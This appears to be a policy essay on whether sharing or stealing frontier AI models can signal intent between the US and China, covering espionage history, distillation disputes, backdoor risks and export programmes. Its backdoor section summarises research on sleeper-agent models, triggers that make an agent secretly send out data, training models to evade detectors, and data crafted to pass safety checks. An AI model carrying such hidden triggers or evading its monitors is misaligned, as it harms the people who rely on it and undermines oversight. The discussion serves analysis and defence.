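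The leader may also have expected a thief. Jervis studied how states manipulate indices, and an index that rivals trust is worth faking. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a target that observes its circumstances and then acts, while a spy who may be watching decides how boldly to move against it. The target wants its action to suit those circumstances but also to mislead the spy. A government in this position could plant reassuring memos in its archives. It could not falsify all its plans without confusing the officials who have to carry them out, so a large haul of working documents is harder to fake than one memo. The victim may also have left sabotaged technology for the thief to find.

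### Could the leader have left the door open?

A leader could in principle signal benign intent by deliberately letting a rival steal a model. A president who wanted to reassure Beijing, but who could not defend a gift in Congress, might quietly leave a laboratory poorly guarded. But the rival could not tell deliberate lax security from negligence, so the theft would reveal little about the president's intent. Suppose negligence allows a theft 30% of the time whether or not the leader is benign, and another 5% of benign leaders allow one deliberately. If the rival initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the leader is benign, a successful theft raises that estimate only to 44%. The rival would learn far more if the president told it that the laboratory was unguarded, but the transfer would then be a secret gift.

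A dominance seeker might also guard its models better because it has more to lose. In the running example, the lead is worth 10 to a dominance seeker and 3 to a benign leader, so the dominance seeker should be willing to spend more on security. If thefts succeeded against 30% of benign leaders and 20% of dominance seekers, a successful theft would raise the rival's estimate that the leader is benign to 50%. But a benign leader that fears its rival would also spend heavily. And in the United States, private companies guard most of the valuable models, so a break-in at one of them is better evidence about its security budget than about the president's aims. The likelihood ratio is probably not exactly 1, but a thief would probably struggle to tell whether it is above or below 1.

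### What Stalin knew at Potsdam

Soviet spies penetrated the American atomic bomb project well before Hiroshima. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, about six weeks before the first test. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the laboratory, also passed on secrets.

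Harry Truman knew nothing of this when he walked over to Stalin at the Potsdam conference on 24 July. Without bringing his own interpreter, he casually mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of "unusual destructive force", but did not say it was atomic. As Truman remembered it, Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. Truman's advisers had suggested in June that he might also say he hoped to discuss the weapon's future with the Soviets, but he left that out.

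Stalin could not infer anything about American aims from Fuchs's success, since a benign government could have hired Fuchs as easily as one bent on dominance. But the stolen secrets let Stalin compare what Truman told him with what Truman knew, and see how much Truman was holding back. If Stalin had known nothing about the bomb, he might have taken Truman's remark as a small courtesy. Marshal Georgy Zhukov later recalled that Stalin and Molotov took it as an attempt to gain leverage, and that Stalin spoke of speeding up the Soviet bomb project.

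The spies had also shown Stalin that the Americans were building the bomb with Britain and keeping it from him. Excluding him was a choice, so it could count as evidence of American intent, though probably not much, because a benign government also had good reasons to keep a wartime secret from a police state. If a benign government would have told Stalin one time in five, and a dominance-seeking one would have told him one time in 20, his exclusion should have lowered a 40% estimate that the government was benign only to 36%. Britain's inclusion showed that Washington trusted Britain more, but a government can distrust an ally without wanting to subordinate it.

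Stalin already knew about the atomic bomb from his spies when Truman hinted at it at Potsdam. A state that had stolen a rival's AI model could similarly use what it knew to judge an offer to share AI. If China secretly held a copy of the best American model and Washington offered a weaker one as its best, Beijing would know the offer was dishonest. If Washington offered the model Beijing already had, Beijing would gain nothing technically but could still learn something about American intentions, provided Washington didn't know about the theft. American officials would believe they were giving up their lead, which a state seeking dominance would be reluctant to do. Once they discovered the theft, they would give up almost nothing by making the same offer, so it would be poor evidence of goodwill.

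### Calm without trust

Stealing the leader's models can make a rival less likely to attack, even if the rival remains just as suspicious of the leader's intentions. In the earlier cyberattack example, the rival would lose 100 if the leader dominated it. An attack had a 60% chance of preventing this, but the rival would lose 5 by attacking. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60% chance that the leader seeks dominance and a 50% chance that the leader's AI would let it succeed. An attack would then prevent an expected loss of 18, so it is worthwhile. If the rival steals the models and the leader's chance of success drops to 10%, an attack would prevent an expected loss of only 3.6, so the rival waits.

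This calm lasts only as long as the stolen models remain competitive. If the leader builds better ones and its chance of success returns to 50%, the expected loss returns to 18. Suppose a convincing gift had instead lowered the rival's estimate that the leader seeks dominance to 10%. The rival would then expect an attack to prevent a loss of only 3, even after the leader had regained its full advantage, and it would still wait. (This assumes that the leader's intentions haven't changed in the meantime.)

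The Soviet Union used espionage to narrow the American lead in atomic weapons. The bomb it tested in August 1949 closely copied the American plutonium design, and historians often estimate that spying saved it a year or two. There is little sign that Stalin trusted Washington more as a result, and he may not have become calmer either. In early 1950 he approved North Korea's plan to invade the South, and historians count his new bomb among the reasons, along with the Communist victory in China.

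The spying also hardened American policy. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Congress was working on its atomic energy law, and strengthened the legislators who wanted strict secrecy. The law Congress passed that summer barred sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. After the Soviet test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that could restore the American lead.

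### How copying a model's answers differs from stealing it

The main dispute over AI theft in 2026 was about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

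A state that steals weights gets the whole model at once, including any abilities the developer has kept from the public. It can also steal a model that nobody outside the company has used. A company that copies a model's answers can learn only from models it can question, and it acquires selected skills rather than the original's full range. It also needs its own model to train and the chips to train it. A thief who steals trade secrets may learn how to build the next model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer whom American prosecutors indicted in 2024 on charges of passing AI secrets to two Chinese companies.

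Distillation also isn't plainly theft. American developers routinely distil their own models, and they sell answers to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using those answers to build competing models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If that is right, the Chinese companies took something that Anthropic sells, but not to them or for that purpose. Beijing can learn little about American intentions from the sale, because a company would sell answers for money whether or not its government had benign intentions.

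American officials think the copying has mattered a great deal. A September advisory on distillation from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), names six Chinese companies and calls the practice the core of their development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. But the dates in their account of DeepSeek conflict. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by the middle of 2025 to train R1 and V3, yet R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 not until August. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

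### Washington's threat and Beijing's reply

The victim of a theft chooses how to respond, though not whether the theft happens. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened to impose financial sanctions on Chinese companies and add them to the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. "Open source is not open season on American IP," he wrote, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). Moonshot credited Kimi K3's performance to changes it had made to the model's design.

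China's commerce ministry answered that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. In China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), a spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard, saying many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September, after the Americans made new accusations, the ministry called them proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It promised countermeasures if Washington acted, but also offered talks.

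The threat of sanctions was weaker evidence than the ministry made it sound. A benign government also wants to protect its companies' investments. Suppose benign leaders punish this kind of copying 70% of the time and dominance seekers 90%. Punishment should lower Beijing's estimate that the United States is benign from 40% to 34%, while open tolerance should raise it to 67%. (The ministry's statements don't show what Chinese leaders privately concluded, since they had reason to denounce sanctions whatever they believed.)

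Tolerance is hard to recognise, though. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the United States had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation. A hopeful official in Beijing might have seen this as restraint, but American officials may have been saving the threat of listing for trade negotiations, or listening to the nearly 200 American start-ups that, according to the Chinese ministry, wanted to keep using Chinese models. Governments also tolerate some spying to preserve good relations, and a state seeking dominance might value those relations for what it could gain from them.

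Meanwhile, the United States was taking other steps against such copying. In April, a House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes. The security agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so that these would be less useful for training. By November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the American government and AI companies were both clamping down on the methods that Chinese developers had relied on.

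The United States could turn the same copying into a signal by licensing it. Chinese companies would get much the same answers from American models as before, but with the US government's permission. The licence would be evidence of benign intent only if the government could otherwise have stopped most of the copying. If it could not, even a government seeking dominance would lose little by granting the licence.

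## Can a recipient trust that a shared model hides no backdoor?

A state that accepts a model as a gift gets whatever the leader chose to send, while a spy who copies one from the leader's computers probably gets the version the leader uses. The gift might contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model's maker can trigger after handing it over. For example, the model might write excellent code for years, then insert a flaw into a power company's software when a certain phrase appears in its instructions. Beijing would have to consider that risk before using an American model for anything important or taking the gift as a sign of goodwill.

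### How suspicion defeats the signal

Suppose a clean model is worth 5 to the recipient and a rigged one would do it harm of 20. If *r* is the probability that the model is rigged, accepting it makes sense only when

5(1 − *r*) > 20*r*,

which means that *r* must be below 20%.

Suppose also that a benign leader would send a clean model and a dominance seeker would send a rigged one. A recipient that thinks the leader is 40% likely to be benign then faces a 60% chance that the model is rigged, so it should refuse. It should accept only if it already thinks the leader is more than 80% likely to be benign, in which case it has little need for reassurance.

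The offer is also worthless as a signal if the leader expects its rival to refuse, because the leader can then offer its best model without giving anything up.

Planting a backdoor reduces what a leader with bad intentions loses by sharing, provided the recipient would accept the model. In the running example, a dominance seeker that shares its whole lead loses 10 and gains trust worth 6, so it prefers not to share. But a backdoor would give it some control over whatever the recipient built on the model. If that control is worth 6, its loss falls from 10 to 4, and the gain in trust puts it ahead by 2. A benign leader that sends a clean model also comes out ahead by 2, because it loses 3 and gains trust worth 5. Both types would therefore share, and the recipient would learn nothing about which one it faced.

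### Precedents for rigged technology

American intelligence has rigged technology sold to foreign governments before. From 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, doctored cipher machines made by the Swiss company Crypto AG to read the messages sent on them, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* The two agencies also secretly owned the company. The Washington Post found in a 2020 investigation, reprinted by the Daily Herald, that more than 120 countries bought its equipment, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican.

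According to the Swiss National Museum (2020), Crypto AG made secure machines for NATO countries and Switzerland and less secure ones for everyone else. An American ally's satisfaction with its copy of a model would therefore be poor evidence that China's copy was safe. China could ask to compare the weights of the two copies number by number, which is easier than comparing two machines. But a leader could put the same backdoor in every copy if no one else knew the trigger.

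Crypto AG stayed in business despite rumours that its machines were rigged. Schneier (2020) notes in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that people had long known about the rigging and that the new documents mainly added details. According to Wikipedia's article *Crypto AG*, the Soviet Union and China were never customers, although several countries friendly to them were. Whatever their reasons, the two states with most to fear from American codebreakers avoided the rigged machines.

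In 1981 France told Ronald Reagan about a KGB colonel, code-named Farewell, who had supplied 4,000 documents on Soviet technological espionage. The documents showed which Western products the Soviet Union was still trying to steal or buy. In *The Farewell Dossier*, an article for the CIA's journal, Gus Weiss recalls proposing in January 1982 that the United States supply altered versions of some of these products that would seem genuine on arrival but fail later. He writes that doctored computer chips reached Soviet military equipment and that faulty plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss was proud of the scheme, so he may overstate the harm it did.

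He also mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, but no explosion. Thomas Reed, a former American air force secretary, later wrote that sabotaged software caused a huge explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982. That story is disputed, and former Soviet officials have denied it.

Weiss argued that the operation would succeed even if a double agent exposed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had collected. That distrust suited a government that wanted to hold the Soviet Union back, but it would be a serious obstacle for a leader trying to reassure a rival. The Pentagon had also planted misleading information about space defence, and a few years later Reagan offered to share missile defences with Gorbachev. Even if Gorbachev had believed that the Americans would deliver them, he would have had good reason to check what they sent.

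China has already raised such fears about American chips. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that American experts had claimed the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* connects the summons to the proposed Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled AI chips to include location tracking.

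The regulator based its complaint on what Americans had proposed and could do, and it may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers or gain leverage in trade talks. The complaint still suggests that special chips meant to hold an AI leader to a promise to share its models would raise similar suspicions, because features that let one government verify or control how another uses a chip can easily look like a backdoor.

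Americans have been wary of Chinese models too. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models were much more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions hidden in material they were working on. Two months later the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously flawed code up to 50% more often when a request mentioned subjects Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. This resembles a backdoor, but CrowdStrike thought it was more likely an accidental result of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line. So testers can find a dangerous pattern without learning whether anyone planted it.

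### What can a model hide?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any feasible test. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that shows how to change any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The bank can submit as many applications as it likes, but without the key it can't feasibly find one on which the rigged model and an honest version disagree.

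A dishonest firm could rig any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) in this way, but the backdoor is guaranteed to stay hidden only from a bank that tests the model from outside. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simpler kinds of network, even an inspector with the weights and training data could not feasibly tell a rigged model from one without a backdoor. Both proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions. Roughly, anyone who could reliably spot the backdoor could also solve mathematical problems that experts think are far too hard for any computer.

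*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended the result for full inspection to a class of deeper networks. The backdoored and clean models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, which could help someone get past an image-recognition system, for example.

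These networks must meet conditions that today's large language models don't. Bogdanov and colleagues note that a construction by other researchers covers language models but depends on cryptographic tools too inefficient for practical use. The proofs therefore don't show that Washington could hide an undetectable backdoor in a model like Claude Mythos, but they do rule out any inspection method that would work on every kind of model.

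Less exotic backdoors are already practical in language models. In the 2024 "sleeper agents" study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation and harmfully when the context changed. One cue was the current year, according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the harmful behaviour persisted through later safety training. It also describes a similar backdoor in an AI agent, a model that can use software tools. When the date given to the agent was in 2026, the agent added a hidden action that sent data to an outsider. Without changing the date, a recipient could test a model with such a trigger for months and see nothing wrong.

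### What auditors can and cannot establish

IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, funded research on hidden backdoors for several years. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, found that searching a model's weights for statistical oddities is fast but much weaker on large models than on small ones. It works best when the inspector also has clean models for comparison. Working backwards to find the input that triggers the backdoor was more successful but took far more computing power. Even after auditors find a backdoor, they can't be certain of removing it completely.

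Attackers can also make backdoors harder to find by making them less reliable. In one test of language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean models from ones whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. The detectors' results varied widely on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier test of question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors made only a small difference. An unreliable backdoor might still suit a state that planned to trigger it hundreds of times.

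Detection has improved since the programme ended. Microsoft built a scanner that searches for a trigger without knowing what it is or what it does. On one of the harder tasks, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), but the scanner offers no formal guarantee. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds phrases close to a trigger without setting off the backdoor. On a model whose trigger contained the word "DEPLOYMENT", it found phrases such as "you are now deployed". An auditor would then know where to look more closely. AI systems can also do some of the searching. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), they uncovered hidden goals in test models.

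Catching a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. Simple detectors that read a model's internal activity have predicted with almost perfect accuracy when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, even when the detectors were built without knowledge of the trigger. But researchers had built those sleeper agents for experiments, whereas a government that knew about the detectors could train its model to evade them.

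*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives defenders some theoretical encouragement. It considers backdoors that an attacker plants only by choosing the labels on training examples, so that the model learns which inputs should set off the bad behaviour. Because the model learns the trigger rule through training, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule by repeating that training.

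But some of those examples must be inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a state testing a shared model may not have any. The theorem also doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights, and a leader sending a finished model could insert one that way.

Auditors can therefore find many backdoors but can't certify that a large language model has none. Whether that is good enough depends partly on what the leader expects. If dominance seekers always sent rigged models, inspectors would have to catch five out of six of them to cut the recipient's risk from 60% to 20%. But a much weaker inspection could deter a dominance seeker from sending one, because a discovered backdoor would be strong evidence that the sender was hostile. If discovery made the dominance seeker worse off by 10 and successful deception made it better off by 2, it would not send a rigged model when it expected inspectors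 to catch more than one in six.

A benign leader also gains 2 from a successful gift. If a false alarm would leave it worse off by 10, it will share only if inspectors wrongly flag fewer than one in six clean models. That threshold could be a problem, because Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural trojans", exploitable weaknesses that come from learning the wrong lesson, such as associating cows with grass. An inspector who found one in an American model might have trouble convincing Beijing that it was an accident.

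Deterrence also fails if the leader is confident that nobody will find its backdoor, and the leader may know techniques that the recipient's experts don't. Still, a recipient that insists on inspection makes honest sharing a more informative signal. Inspectors need the weights, so the leader has to give away much more than it would by offering access to a model on its own computers. A leader seeking dominance would also have to weigh the risk that inspectors would find a backdoor.

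### Running the model in isolation

A recipient could instead run the model on computers with no outside connection. The model then could not send secrets abroad, and the leader could not contact it directly. But a date could still trigger the backdoor, as could a document that someone asks the model to summarise. The model's work also has to leave the isolated computers to be useful, so engineers might install code it wrote that contains a hidden flaw.

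Isolating a shared model makes it less dangerous but also less useful, because it can't search the internet or work inside companies' systems. Suppose isolation cuts the harm from a rigged model from 20 to 5 and the value of a clean one from 5 to 2. The recipient should then accept the model if the chance of rigging is below 29%, compared with 20% without isolation. A recipient that thinks the chance is 60% should still refuse.

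Isolation also has a mixed effect on how much the sender loses. If it reduces the value of hidden control from 6 to 2, a dominance seeker loses 8 by sending a rigged model, which is more than the rival's trust is worth to it. But if isolation also halves what the recipient can do with the model, the sender gives up only half as much of its lead. The dominance seeker's loss then falls to 3, which is less than the trust is worth, so sending a rigged model is worthwhile again. Isolation therefore strengthens the signal only if it disables the backdoor without making the model much less useful.

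### Training a copy from the leader's data and methods

The most thorough remedy is for the recipient to ask for the leader's data and methods and train its own model. This rules out some of the backdoors that are hardest to find. In Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions that withstand full inspection, the trainer tampers with the random numbers used in training, which the recipient would now choose itself. The leader also couldn't write a backdoor directly into the weights, because it would never handle them. It would have to tamper with the data or the training code, and Kaneko's theorem suggests that at least some backdoors planted through data can be reconstructed.

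Training the leader's finished model a little further would be less effective. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can survive such training, and the sleeper agents' backdoors survived it in practice.

The recipient would still have to check the data, which may contain billions of documents. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues asked Claude to produce training data that would pass an automated safety check but still leave a small test model misaligned, meaning that it would pursue harmful aims. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The test deliberately favoured the attacker by letting it practise against the check, and Anthropic uses such checks as only one of several defences. A recipient that kept its own checks secret would be harder to fool, because the sender could not practise against them.

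Checking the data in separate batches can also miss a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small model on 5,000 suspect examples meant to make it answer in German, though none contained a German word. The model never answered in German. When they mixed the same examples with 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt contained a particular name, and never when it didn't. Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples provided the contrast needed to link the behaviour to the name, which appeared in every suspect example.

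The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. In one experiment, the rate of misaligned answers under a trigger rose from 7% to 16% when the researchers added clean data. But a recipient that tested a suspicious batch, found nothing wrong, and then diluted it with its own data to be safe might create the backdoor it was trying to avoid. It would also need to test the model trained on the full mixture.

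Data written by the leader's models carries a further risk. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. For example, a model learned to prefer owls from lists of numbers produced by a model that liked owls. This happens only when the two models have the same starting weights, so a recipient can avoid it by starting from weights of its own. That wouldn't prevent every problem, because Clarke and colleagues also got their dilution effect with data no model had written, namely bird names from a nineteenth-century book.

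The recipient might be safest taking only the methods and applying them to its own data. The leader would then find it much harder to hide a trigger, though a false or missing step could still waste months of work, as the faulty plans did in Soviet factories. The recipient would also need enough computing power to repeat the leader's training. China is short of advanced chips, and the leader might have a better model by the time China finished.

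The sender loses more if the recipient retrains the model than if it inspects or isolates it, because retraining also teaches the recipient how to build later models. Suppose that a dominance seeker would lose 20 and a benign leader 6 by handing over everything needed to train its best model, twice what each would lose by sharing clean weights. The benign leader would refuse, since trust is worth only 5 to it. But it could hand over the full data and methods for an older model and lose perhaps 40% as much, or 2.4, which is less than the trust is worth. A dominance seeker that did the same would lose 8 for trust worth 6, unless it could poison the data without the recipient noticing. An older model that China could rebuild for itself might therefore be better evidence of goodwill than the newest American model delivered as finished weights.

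## When does sharing look like a bid to make the recipient dependent?

Even an offer of excellent technology with no backdoors could be a trap if the recipient came to rely on something the leader could take away. A recipient that rents access to the newest model, or builds its industries around the leader's chips, needs the leader's continued permission, while one that uses the leader's methods to build an older model for itself doesn't need the leader afterwards.

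### How a supplier gains leverage

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account of this kind of power. Farrell and Newman point out that money and information travel through networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

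When Donald Trump reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, for example, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies, including some that might have had no presence in the United States. The sanctions hurt largely because the United States is central to global finance.

Besides a central position, the state needs laws and institutions that let it give orders to the companies running the hub. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies had these for the messages banks send one another, so they could watch the traffic and cut countries off. On the internet, the United States could watch the traffic but had no domestic institutions for excluding another state.

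When a shared model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer's government might order the company to stop answering the recipient country's questions or to hand those questions over. Other forms of sharing give the government less power over the recipient.

| What the recipient gets | What the supplier can later withhold | Can the supplier watch how the recipient uses it? |
|---|---|---|
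| Access to a model on the supplier's computers | Everything, within hours | Yes |
| Chips | New chips, repairs and software updates | Not easily |
| Model weights | Later models | No, if the recipient runs them on its own computers |
| Training methods | Later discoveries | No |

A supplier can demand more when its technology is harder to replace. If the recipient has no alternative and would lose 8 by being cut off, it should give in to any demand that leaves it less than 8 worse off. If it has kept a slightly worse model of its own running and would lose only 1 by switching, the supplier can get very little from it.

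A supplier that carries out its threat also loses sales and frightens its other customers. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose view Farrell and Newman dispute, argued that dependence is usually mutual and that lopsided networks tend to even out as new hubs appear. That might describe AI in a decade, but in 2026 a country that lost access to the best American models could not get equally good ones elsewhere.

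### Why a revocable gift costs less

In the running example, a dominance seeker won't permanently give up its whole lead, because it would lose 10 to gain trust worth 6.

Suppose a hostile leader can withdraw the shared technology in a crisis, and 60% of its lead's value of 10 comes from having the technology to itself during that crisis. Sharing then loses it only 4 and gains it 6, so it comes out ahead by 2. If the rival's dependence also gives it leverage worth 3, it comes out ahead by 5. A benign leader would share on these terms too, so the rival learns nothing about the leader's intent from the offer.

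Without leverage, the gift deters a dominance seeker only if the seeker can recover at most 40% of the lead's value by revoking the gift. With leverage worth 2, the limit falls to 20%.

But a benign leader may also insist on being able to revoke its gift. The frightened benign leader described earlier valued its lead at 9 and would not give all of it up for trust worth 5. If it could recover 60% of its lead by revoking the gift, it would risk only 3.6 and would share. Revocable terms therefore attract both frightened benign leaders and dominance seekers, and the rival can't easily tell them apart.

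Dependence might also keep the peace without creating trust. Nye has argued that states whose economies are entangled are less likely to launch cyberattacks that would also damage themselves. In the earlier cyberattack example, the rival lost 5 by attacking the leader's AI project and prevented an expected loss of 18. If the rival's own factories and hospitals relied on models in the datacentres it was thinking of attacking, it might lose 20 instead, and it would hold back. But the same dependence makes the rival easier to subordinate. If this raises the leader's chance of achieving dominance from 50% to 60%, an attack prevents an expected loss of 21.6, and the rival again has a reason to attack.

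### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which explains why the US government wants other countries to use American AI. The order set up the American AI Exports Program, which is open to allies and partners but not to China. Chinese officials can still read the order, and it is the best available guide to what Washington hopes to gain when it shares AI with anyone.

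The order calls for "full-stack" packages, which cover everything a customer needs to use AI. Each package has five layers:

- chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security measures for those models
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming.

The order's stated purpose is to have American technology, standards and ways of governing AI "adopted worldwide", in order to strengthen alliances and "secure our continued technological dominance". It also aims to reduce international dependence on AI from America's adversaries. It doesn't mention any risk in depending on the United States.

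The Commerce Department set the detailed terms in April 2026. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, and Americans must generally own and control the company behind the model. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. In return, American officials may promote a chosen package abroad, speed up its export licences and refer it for federal financing. They don't guarantee any of this, so they could still refuse a licence after a foreign government picks a package.

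Companies submitted 78 applications by the June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 winning groups. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, to match the administration's new term, "super intelligence". A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for single deals without offering all five layers. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), one of the winners, the business software company Salesforce, offers AI agents that run on its own cloud on American infrastructure. A ministry that bought this package would be renting it, and would need Salesforce to keep the service running.

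The United States also makes large deals with single governments. In late November it agreed to allow tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chip exports to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

### Would a foreign government see a service or a trap?

The programme's sponsors say it supports American jobs and gives trusted partners secure systems. The International Trade Administration quotes William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, as hoping that the next generation of the world's AI infrastructure will be built on American "technology, standards, and values". *American AI Exports Program* (2025), a comment to the Commerce Department from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, makes the strategic case more bluntly, calling the plan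 a strong opportunity for the United States to "cement its lead over China".

A better argument, from the customer's side, is that without an American offer many countries might rely on China alone, much as some came to rely on Chinese equipment for their 5G phone networks. A country that can choose between two suppliers is less dependent on either.

Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) accepts this logic but doubts that the programme will win over the governments it is meant for. Many want American technology without looking dependent on Washington, and a package with the US government's name on it makes that harder. France, for example, put its national health data on Microsoft's cloud, but switched to a domestic supplier after years of controversy over whether the US government could get at the data (the panopticon effect). The article recommends letting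 foreign governments say what they need and choose among competing American companies, so that no single vendor can lock them in. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, similarly advised the department in published comments to fit projects to the importing country's own aims (CNAS, 2025).

Even these critics want some dependence. Just Security advises officials to favour uses of AI that are "sticky", meaning hard for a customer to replace. This is ordinary business advice, but when a government is paying for the stickiness, a foreign official could reasonably wonder whether it has another purpose.

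The rules leave customers some freedom to buy one layer without the rest. A package may include an open-weight model, which the customer could in principle copy and keep. In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the chips or the model for its own country. A government that ran an open-weight American model in its own datacentre and trained its own engineers to maintain it would be much harder to coerce than one that rented Salesforce's agents.

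"Technological dominance" may only mean outselling China. But if the United States offered China a similar package, Beijing could easily conclude from the order's wording that the offer was a bid for dominance rather than a sign of restraint.

### How one word spoiled a chip sale

Sharing looks like a bid to make the recipient dependent when the sharer describes it that way, as the US commerce secretary did in July 2025. The Trump administration had just reversed an earlier ban and let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Defending the decision on CNBC on 15 July, Howard Lutnick said the United States didn't sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, and wanted to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). In a longer extract printed by Quartz, he said China was "more than capable" of building its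 own chips, so the United States wanted to stay one step ahead and keep China buying American ones.

The same day, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said it was important to take market share from Huawei, China's leading chip designer (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

Both men were probably speaking to Americans who thought the sale would help a rival. To satisfy them, an official has to argue that China is getting little and that the United States will gain a hold over it. A Chinese official hearing the same interview would learn that the chips were second-rate and that the sale was meant to make China rely on them. Any president who offered to share AI with China would also face both audiences, and it is hard to think of a defence of the offer that would please one without alarming the other.

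Chinese leaders found the remarks "insulting", according to a Financial Times story summarised in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. China's internet, economic planning and industry regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 and pushed them harder towards Chinese chips. Some companies held off or cut their orders. Tom's Hardware noted that talk of addiction recalls the Opium Wars, after which China had to legalise opium and give up territory, including Hong Kong.

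Lutnick's insult gave officials who favoured Chinese chips a useful argument, but they might have won without it. Beijing already wanted customers for Huawei, and its internet regulator was questioning Nvidia about suspected backdoors.

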